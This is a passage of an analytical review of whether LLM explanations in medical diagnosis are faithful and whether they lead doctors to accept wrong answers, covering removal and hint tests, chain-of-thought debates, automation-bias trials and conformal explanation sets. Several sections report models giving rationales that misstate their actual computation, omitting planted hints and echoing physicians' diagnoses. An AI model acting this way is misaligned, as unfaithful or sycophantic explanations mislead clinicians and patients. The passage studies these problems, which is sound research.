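One question that Afolabi and colleagues used describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells full of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. When they removed "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, and his hair, skin and blood cells still pointed to the same disease. A specialist who had relied on all of these findings would not change the diagnosis either.

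A simple example shows how far this can distort the results. Suppose a model adds up points for each diagnosis. Three findings give the leading diagnosis 2 points each, and its rival has 3 points, so the leader wins by 6 to 3. Removing any one finding still leaves it ahead by 4 to 3, so a rationale that cites all three findings scores 0 out of 3, even though they were the model's only reasons. If each finding is worth only 1.2 points, the leader wins by 3.6 to 3, removing any one finding reverses the result, and the same rationale scores 3 out of 3. The score therefore depends on how close the decision was. It would be lower on easy questions, which models tend to get right, and Bolla and colleagues found this pattern.

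Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, measured how far a diagnosis leads its closest rival, using open models whose probabilities they could read. In a case of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, they removed the family history of the disease. One model's lead for this diagnosis fell by 9.50 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the ratio of the two probabilities shrank by a factor of about 13,000. The diagnosis still came first, so a test based only on the final answer would have counted the family history as irrelevant.

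An unchanged answer can be a good sign. According to *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026), a reliable diagnostic model's answer should change very little when a secondary symptom is removed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* notes that removing one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that their test gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence, and Bolla and colleagues list redundant clues as a limitation.

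Redundancy doesn't show that the rationales are faithful, though. A model that memorised the question in training would also keep its answer after a removal, and exam questions have been public for years. Removing one piece of evidence at a time can also miss real faults. Liao and colleagues tested combinations of eight pieces of evidence in each of 500 cases, and medical reviewers judged 11 of the resulting effects invalid. In one, the absence of recent travel made a model favour Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Testing single pieces of evidence found none of the 11, and testing pairs found four.

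Removing all the cited findings together would avoid much of the redundancy, but it would need a comparison, because deleting enough of any question will change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) make such a comparison for single words in *ICE*. They keep the words that an explanation marks as important, delete the rest, and check whether the prediction survives better than it does with 50 random sets of the same size. In 18 of 56 settings, the marked words did worse than random ones on average. The results also depended on the method of removal. For one model, the marked words beat random sets 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the other words, but only 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other texts. Neither medical study made a comparison with random or uncited words, so their figures of 10% and 23.3% are weak evidence for or against faithfulness. The hint results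 don't have this problem, because the hint's influence on the answer is clear.

### Can written reasoning explain a model?

Researchers disagree about how well a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") explains its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that it isn't a sufficient explanation without further checks. They consider a rationale faithful if the conclusion depends on the stated steps and every critical cause is mentioned. They also ask for sound reasoning, but waver on whether it is necessary.

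Barez and colleagues give an example from research on the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When the researchers asked for an explanation, the output described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues think such mismatches between explanation and computation are likely to persist because a model computes along many routes at once, while a written rationale can follow only one. If one route fails, another can take over, which would be another reason answers survive removals.

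They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods. In 21.7% of them, the main claims relied on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The researchers checked the 35 medical papers by hand and found that 14 relied on this assumption.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what a user might want to do with an explanation. If it is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will answer in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles of people, including patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or recurrent breast cancer, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different person, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the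 explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models, and averaged 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar experiment that includes human users, and Mayne and colleagues call its results positive.

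Most of these gains may not come from anything the explanation reveals about the model itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for example from 34.2% to 31.2% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Across the five model families, the replacement kept 88% to 95% of the original gain. Apparently, a plausible medical argument from any model helps to predict a model that mostly behaves plausibly. The model's own explanation still had a consistent advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that it contains some information about how that model works.

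Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were worse than none, leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. In the breast cancer data, this happened most often when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Such an explanation would mislead a doctor who used it to predict the model's answer for the next patient. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

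Newer papers also dispute what hint tests show. Mayne and colleagues think falling for planted cues is becoming less common, so the models doctors now use may follow wrong hints less often than the 2025 models did. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a rationale which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In its tests, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of producing at least one faithful rationale in 16 attempts at the same question when the hint was a professor's opinion. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata. The difference between an incomplete rationale and a false one matters for a theory of how models work, but it matters less to a doctor who asks once and reads one rationale.

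That doctor may not see the most informative text. Many models now write a long passage of reasoning before the answer they show the user. *Lie to Me* (2026) found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of these passages but in only 28.6% of the visible answers. A keyword search can't establish that a model properly explained the hint's influence, but the gap suggests that a vendor who hides the reasoning may also hide useful warnings.

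The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring, and that on hard problems a model may need the written steps to reach its answer. On either view, a doctor treating an individual patient can use the rationale as a list of claims to check, but not as proof of how the model reached its answer.

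### Importance scores are explanations too

The scores used to build an explanation uncertainty set are also the model's own account of its answer, so the same doubts apply to them. Li and Huai's guarantee would hold even if the scores were useless, so it is not evidence for their claim that such explanations "can effectively reveal the underlying reasoning process".

Calibration could even favour unfaithful scores. For example, two models might answer the question about the injured football player. The first has memorised the answer from its training but gives high scores to "lateral", "twisting" and the other words an orthopaedic surgeon would pick. The second bases its answer on the word "college", because many of the torn menisci in its training data belonged to college students. It accurately gives "college" the highest score, but the annotators did not mark that word. If the two models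 behave this way throughout the calibration set, the first gets a high cutoff and short sets, while the second needs a low cutoff and long sets to include enough reference words. A vendor that chose the model with the shorter sets would choose the one whose scores don't reflect how it reached its answer.

Basu and Chakraborty's results suggest that, in practice, an explanation can look right to people without reflecting what drove the model's answer. In three models, they found no detectable correlation between how well the words marked as important matched human annotations and how faithful those words were to the model's reasoning (less than 0.04 in either direction). They calculated the importance scores from the models' internal workings instead of asking the models for them, and the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With about 400 examples per model, they could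 have missed a small correlation but would have detected a strong one.

A set of words can also convey less than a written rationale. It can contain only words from the question, so it can't show that the model remembered the answer. If the doctor adds "I suspect a torn meniscus" and this decides the answer, a faithful set would include "suspect" and "meniscus". Annotators looking for medical evidence would probably not mark the doctor's own guess, so a set that left it out could still have a loss of zero. The encouraging results of Mayne and colleagues don't apply directly to sets of words, because a written explanation can state how a finding affects the answer. From the word "lateral" alone, the doctor can't tell whether a blow from the other side would have led to a different diagnosis.

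Removing words from the text could test the scores. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) erases each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affects the model's prediction, then compares it with the single word the model names as its reason. For the knee question, the test would also need to erase all six words in the set together, since "tackled" and "twisting" may support the same diagnosis, and compare the effect with that of erasing six random words. The paper also trains models to name the words that erasure identifies. Unlike calibration against annotators' marks, this training at least aims directly at faithfulness.

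## Do model explanations lead doctors to accept wrong answers?

Doctors often accept wrong answers from AI systems, but how much the explanations contribute is less clear. Even a rationale that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer could help, because a doctor may notice a step that doesn't fit the patient. It could also make a wrong answer more convincing. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show some doctors a wrong answer with its rationale and others the same answer without one. Few have done this, and apparently none have used a short list of words as the explanation.

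### Wrong advice misleads even trained doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, and a suggested answer alone may cause it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

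The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap may be because correct suggestions raised accuracy. Sánchez also notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert, so the problem isn't specific to machines.

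In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half could see the original recommendations, while the other half could see a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

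Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

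These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points. The harm to physicians who consulted ChatGPT may have been greater still, because only about 70% in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

The trial shows that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rationale, because no group saw a wrong diagnosis without one. It also had no group without AI and no group without training, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice or whether the training helped. Qazi and colleagues have since tested a warning signal meant to reduce automation bias, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

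### Doctors can also ignore good advice

Some earlier results suggested the opposite problem, that doctors fail to accept correct answers. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores, although the model alone did far better. The trial had only 50 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, so a modest benefit is still possible.

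The researchers suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. They didn't test these possibilities. If the physicians did dismiss correct suggestions, a more convincing rationale from GPT-4 would have helped.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors change their minds. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing possible heart trouble and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they either read a prepared response from GPT-4 or asked it their own questions, and could then revise their choice. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

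Much of the improvement came from the first question, where only 12% of physicians had initially and correctly chosen to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. The physicians were willing to change their first answers. But the researchers report that by May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes answered the same question by recommending a stress test within two to three days, an answer they counted as wrong. Physicians who were equally willing to change a correct answer would do worse after seeing that recommendation.

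### One model, three formats

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of explanation. They gave 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists made 2,020 assessments in total, typing their diagnoses without seeing any answer options.

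A control group of 24 radiologists had no help from a model. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step rationale leading to one diagnosis.

| Format | Radiologists | Average length | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help (95% confidence interval) |
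|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists given step-by-step rationales also did better than those given a single diagnosis, by 7.2 points, and those given lists, by 9.7 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such rationales help physicians find and correct the model's errors.

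Their figures on adherence, the share of cases in which a doctor's final answer matches the model's, only partly support this. For the lists, the table counts a match with the first diagnosis:

| Model's diagnosis | Model's explanation | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
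| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong answers far more often when they saw a list of diagnoses than when they saw a step-by-step rationale. But those who saw a single diagnosis followed wrong answers as rarely as those who saw a rationale. The experiment therefore suggests that a list made radiologists more likely to accept the model's mistakes, but it doesn't show that reading the model's reasoning helped them reject those mistakes.

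When the diagnosis was right, radiologists given step-by-step rationales followed it about as often whether the reasoning was right (90.8% of the time) or wrong (94.0%). If they had checked the steps and relied on what they found, faulty reasoning should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. Perhaps they compared the diagnosis directly with the scan and paid less attention to the argument.

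These percentages depend on a few cases. Judging by its accuracy, the model was wrong in four of the 20 cases with step-by-step rationales, five with single diagnoses and seven with lists. Some of the wrong answers may simply have been more plausible than others.

The model's accuracy also makes the main result hard to interpret. The model answered one more case out of 20 correctly with a step-by-step prompt than with a prompt for a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct answers about 90% of the time, so that case alone could have raised their average by up to 4.5 points, a large part of the 7.2-point advantage.

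Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways to allow for this, with mixed results. When they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists who saw step-by-step rationales still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis of those who saw a single diagnosis. When they instead adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over lists shrank to 3.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. When they adjusted for decision time and text length, the gain over no help fell from 12.2 points to 4.6.

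The most direct check used only cases in which the correctness of the diagnosis and of the explanation did not vary by format. In those cases, accuracy was 77.6% without help, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with a list and 94.0% with a step-by-step rationale. Step-by-step rationales no longer had an advantage. The researchers respond that this check leaves out the cases where the model's help made the largest difference.

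The percentages and group sizes fit a total of eight cases. Such high accuracy suggests that the model was right in nearly all of them, since radiologists given lists would otherwise have made more mistakes. The check therefore indicates that the format matters little when the model is right, but it provides almost no evidence about the format's effect when the model is wrong.

### Simulated and real consultations

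A doctor who agrees with a model's wrong answer wasn't necessarily misled by it, since the doctor might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a way to estimate how often doctors make the same mistake without seeing the model's answer. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant followed every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions, with brief rationales, in only 140 of them.

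Overall, the assistant helped doctors make correct diagnoses. They could submit up to three per consultation, and the adjusted share of consultations in which at least one was right rose from 62.3% to 74.6%.

When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they couldn't. Many of the matches in the first group would therefore probably have occurred anyway. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points is weak evidence of overreliance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8, P = 0.09). The adherence figures in the radiology experiment don't subtract matches that would have occurred anyway, so they may exaggerate how often the model changed a radiologist's mind.

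An exploratory analysis found that the assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. Bad suggestions may have done more harm in easy cases because doctors were more likely to be right without help. But the researchers defined which cases were hard by the doctors' unaided results, which can by itself produce this pattern. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rationales from that of the suggestions, because doctors always saw them together. One of the paper's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

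A trial with real patients found no sign that doctors were copying a model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to go straight to the consultation. The chatbot took the patient's history and wrote a report with suggested tests and up to three possible diagnoses, including evidence for and against each. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading a report. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone than when they had not used it.

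The researchers looked for automation bias by training a program to distinguish the specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from those on patients who hadn't. The program did no better than chance (P = 0.81). They also found no significant differences in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's text.

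The result is reassuring about copying, although the researchers had made copying difficult by showing the reports only on the patient's phone. It is much weaker evidence about whether specialists accepted wrong diagnoses. A specialist who accepts a wrong diagnosis can describe it in their own words, and counting the diagnoses in a note doesn't show whether they are right. Such a program could also easily miss a few harmful errors among hundreds of notes.

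Other results from the trial suggest that the reports influenced some decisions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for decision-making, and 63 of these named its preliminary diagnoses as one of the most valuable features. The diagnoses in the reports matched the specialists' notes in 66.7% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, the notes were missing, and clear disagreement was rare. A match could mean that the chatbot and the specialist were both right, or that the specialist followed the chatbot. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the researchers didn't plant any errors.

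### Why reasons might raise or lower misplaced trust

A model can describe a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, and readers may take fluent prose as a sign of medical competence. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), some German trainees in general practice named fluent, plausible answers as a source of bias. Three recalled cases where they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by a model's output. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluency leads to misplaced trust but finds no direct test of this. Such a test would change only the style and not the medical content, which none of these trials did.

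Doctors may also anchor on a diagnosis suggested early, looking for findings that support it and no longer considering other diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses, but had little effect afterwards. Early advice might therefore help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong. The trials described here didn't compare early and late advice, but many physicians in Goh and colleagues' chest pain study changed answers they had already given.

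Lists may also make doctors less likely to think of other diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, so a doctor chooses among them even if none fits the patient well. This would explain why doctors in the list group so often followed wrong answers. Researchers could test this by varying the number of diagnoses on the list.

A rationale could reduce misplaced trust if it made the answer easier to check. Sánchez uses ease of checking to explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can look at a suspicious spot that a system marks during a colonoscopy, but checking a diagnosis written in confident prose may take almost as much thought as making the diagnosis independently. A step-by-step rationale might reduce that work by letting the doctor find the exact step they disagree with. The radiology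 experiment came closest to testing this, but radiologists followed wrong answers as often with a rationale as with a single diagnosis.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two studies of AI explanations. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and that adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

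References to medical literature may have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers looked separately at answers with and without a supporting citation:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
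|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians were more willing to accept answers that had a supporting citation, whether the answers were right or wrong. But the researchers seem to have grouped the answers by whether they had support instead of adding citations at random, so the wrong answers with support may have been more plausible to begin with.

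If the citations did cause the difference, whether they helped would depend on how often the model was right when it disagreed with the physician. Consider only cases in which one of them is right and the other wrong, and let p be the share in which the model is right. A citation raises the physician's accuracy by 43 points in those cases and lowers it by 57 points in the rest. The average effect is positive if

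0.43 × p > 0.57 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 57%. With a very accurate model, a feature that simply makes doctors more trusting will therefore improve their average results. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. But the same feature would make doctors worse at catching the model's remaining errors, which is the main reason for having a doctor check its answers.

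### What to expect from a short list of words

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a word set with doctors, because one of its explanation formats was text with the key evidence highlighted. In the study, 22 general practitioners each diagnosed lung conditions in 40 cases with help from a simulated AI system. The researchers presented the system's explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text, and varied how often the system was wrong.

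The doctors trusted the highlighted text most, rating it 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for decision trees and 3.02 for tables. Eight of the 22 preferred it, more than chose any other format. Some said it was familiar and helped them find the important points quickly. But the doctors' accuracy was about the same with every format, between 95.5% and 97.3%.

Because scores were so high and each case had only three possible answers, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It also had no group without explanations, and the researchers don't report how often doctors accepted wrong suggestions in each format. Still, the format with the highest trust didn't have the highest accuracy. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) reports a similar mismatch. Most people in every group found highlights helpful, including two groups whose performance showed no such benefit.

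In *HoT*, a study outside medicine, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and then mark where their answers used those facts. People with limited time checked the highlighted answers faster, in an average of 47 seconds instead of 62, and were better at recognising right answers. But when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make them believe it was right. The participants were not doctors, and they could read the model's full reasoning as well as the highlights.

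These results suggest that a short word list would save doctors a little time and increase their confidence in the answer. They give less reason to expect that it would help doctors catch mistakes. A list may have an advantage over a written rationale because it has no fluent sentences to impress the reader. But its words are true of the patient even when the answer is wrong, so a doctor could mistake familiar facts for evidence for the answer.

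In the knee question, for example, a model might wrongly diagnose a torn lateral collateral ligament, which is on the outer side of the knee. The set could still contain "lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting". "Lateral" would seem to confirm the diagnosis, although a blow to the outer side mainly strains the ligament on the inner side. A step-by-step rationale would probably have to include the claim that the blow tore the ligament on the side where it landed, which a doctor could recognise as a mistake. The word list leaves out this claim, so the doctor has to connect the words to the diagnosis alone and may come up with a better argument for it than the model's.

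Leaving words out of the set could also mislead doctors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI marks. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If doctors use the selected words the way readers use marks on a scan, they may pay less attention to the rest of the case, even when the set has left out an important word such as "pregnant".

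## How could a doctor act on a small explanation set?

A doctor could compare the facts in a small explanation set with their own reasons for a diagnosis. This might reveal a finding that the doctor overlooked, or one that the model seems to have ignored. A doctor could also use an answer set to shorten a list of diagnoses or choose the safest treatment, but those uses only make sense for competing diagnoses, not for the words in an explanation set.

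### What a doctor can do with a set of diagnoses

Hullman and colleagues describe several ways to use an answer set. The simplest is for doctors to check their own judgment by reaching a diagnosis first and then looking for it in the set.

Suppose a doctor examining a knee gives a ligament tear a probability of 1/2, a torn meniscus 1/3 and a fracture 1/6. A set built for 95% coverage then contains only the meniscus and the fracture. A doctor who takes the 95% literally will divide it between these two diagnoses in their old proportions and leave 5% for the ligament:

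| Diagnosis | Before the set | After the set |
|---|---|---|
| Torn meniscus | 33% | 0.95 × 2/3 = 63% |
| Fracture | 17% | 0.95 × 1/3 = 32% |
| Ligament tear | 50% | 5% |

Hullman and colleagues consider this a plausible way for people to reason, but point out that it rests on false beliefs about how the sets work. Because the 95% is only an average, sets may miss ligament tears more often than other injuries. The doctor may also have information that the model wasn't given, such as how the knee felt during the examination. The absence of a ligament tear from the set is a good reason to examine the knee again, but it doesn't justify cutting the probability of a tear from 50% to 5%.

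A doctor can also order tests only for the diagnoses in the set. This saves effort when there are many possible diagnoses, but if the set omits the right one, the doctor may never test for it.

A more cautious doctor can choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. If C is the set and L(a, y) is the harm from taking action a when the patient has diagnosis y, the rule is:

chosen action = the a that minimises [ the maximum of L(a, y) over all y in C ]

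For example, a patient arrives with a suspected stroke. A clot-dissolving drug helps if a clot has blocked an artery, but it makes a bleed in the brain worse. The set contains both diagnoses, and the doctor rates the harms on an invented scale from 0 to 100:

| Action | Harm if it is a clot | Harm if it is a bleed | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug at once | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Do a CT scan first | 5 | 30 | 30 |
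| Neither scan nor treat | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The rule selects the scan because its worst outcome is 30. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best strategy for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit the worst case, provided that α is at most 0.5. The rule ignores how likely each diagnosis is. If the probability of a bleed were 1%, giving the drug at once would cause less harm on average than the scan (1 against about 5), but the rule would still select the scan. Hullman and colleagues conclude that there is no single best way to use a set for someone who wants the best average result.

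The stroke example comes from Lu and colleagues' interviews with four clinicians, who had 5 to 20 years of experience with medical imaging. Lu and colleagues call this use "rule-out", because the doctor wants to exclude a bleed before giving the drug. If the set wrongly contained only the clot, a doctor following the worst-case rule would give the drug at once. Lu and colleagues therefore say that software for this purpose must prioritize detecting bleeds, even if that lowers confidence in its predictions.

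They call the other use "rule-in". In a crowded emergency department, doctors want to identify the patients who may have a critical condition and send the others home. One clinician imagined a doctor with 20 patients, three of whom the software rates as very unlikely to have any abnormality. The doctor might discharge those three after looking at their scans, without waiting for a radiologist.

### Why narrowing and worst-case choice fail for words

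The worst-case rule needs a list of competing possibilities, but the words in an explanation set are normally all true of the patient. For the injured football player, a doctor can't treat the harm of an operation "if it is lateral" and "if it is twisting" as separate cases, because the blow was lateral and the knee did twist.

The doctor could list diagnoses that fit the words and apply the rule to those. But the guarantee applies to the words, so it doesn't ensure that the doctor's list includes the right diagnosis.

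For a similar reason, a doctor can't use an explanation set to narrow down what to consider. Facts left out of the set are still true, whereas diagnoses left out of a good answer set are less likely to be the patient's disease. A patient's kidney failure affects the dose of a drug whether or not the model gave "kidney" a high score. A doctor also can't use a word set to rule a condition in or out, since a patient could still be bleeding when "bleeding" is missing from the set.

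A doctor can use an explanation set as a check, much like a set of diagnoses, by looking in it for the findings behind the diagnosis. A mismatch may mean that the doctor or the model overlooked something, or that the scores don't reflect what the model used. The doctor therefore can't convert a mismatch into a new probability, as was possible with the knee table, but can treat it as a reason to look again.

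An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests that weak advice can help in this way. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 228 US critical care physicians responded to up to six difficult cases each. The physicians chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and another saw one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

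| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendations were often poor, but the physicians who saw them did far better than the recommendations alone. When a recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, with slightly different doses, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. A few wrote that the recommendations had made them think harder about the patient. The lists of options didn't have this effect, and some physicians found conflicting options frustrating.

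This is only weak evidence for checking and against narrowing, because none of the three groups differed significantly from physicians without advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation also chose exactly that treatment more often than those without advice (26.8% against 8.0%), and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. A word set is also less specific than a dose, so it may be less likely to prompt useful deliberation.

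### A procedure for comparing findings

No study seems to have tested how doctors should use word sets. The following procedure is an inference from the evidence on answer sets, unfaithful explanations and automation bias, and it is itself untested:

1. Before seeing the model's answer, write down the most likely diagnosis and the one or two findings that matter most to the decision. Take them from the patient and the record, not from the text typed into the model.
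2. Ask the model about the case without mentioning the suspected diagnosis.
3. Sort the findings into those that both the doctor and the model named, those that only the model named, and those that only the doctor named.
4. Check the model's findings against the record or with the patient.
5. If a decisive finding is missing from the set, check whether the question included it. If it didn't, add the finding and ask again.
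6. If the model's answer could still affect the decision, ask again with a finding removed or changed, each time in a new conversation.
7. Make the decision from the patient's findings, the test results and the usual guidelines.

The question should be neutral because models tend to copy doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's opinion. In a sample of cases where the model received the physician's three diagnoses along with the case, its own list included all three 48% of the time. When it received the case alone, only 3% of the time did its list include all three diagnoses of a physician who had worked on the same case. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) also suggests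 using a neutral prompt and recording the doctor's and the model's judgments separately before sharing a diagnosis, but describes both ideas as hypotheses.

The doctor's list of findings should be short because the sets leave out so many words. Suppose the doctor lists four findings, each a single word that annotators would also have marked, and the set misses each one independently with a probability of 45%. The chance that the set contains all four is 0.55⁴, or about 9%. The doctor would have to investigate a missing finding in 91% of cases and would soon stop doing so. With one finding, the figure is 45%. If the hospital chose α = 0.10 instead, the figures would be 34% for four findings and 10% for one. The procedure would therefore work better with a lower α, even though the sets would be longer.

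The doctor may also have to repeat the questions in step 6, because a model can change its answer for no medical reason. *From Tool to Teammate*, the 2025 preprint of the same trial, reports that the system sometimes gave different participants different diagnoses for the same case. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and removing a finding has no effect. If the doctor asks once with the finding and once without it, the two answers will still differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the doctor asks twice each way, and counts a change only when the answers within each pair match but the two pairs differ, a false alarm occurs about 5% of the time (2 × 0.8² × 0.2²).

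Even a real change in the model's answer is information about the model, not the patient. If a test or an examination can answer the question, the doctor should usually do it first.

### The injured knee

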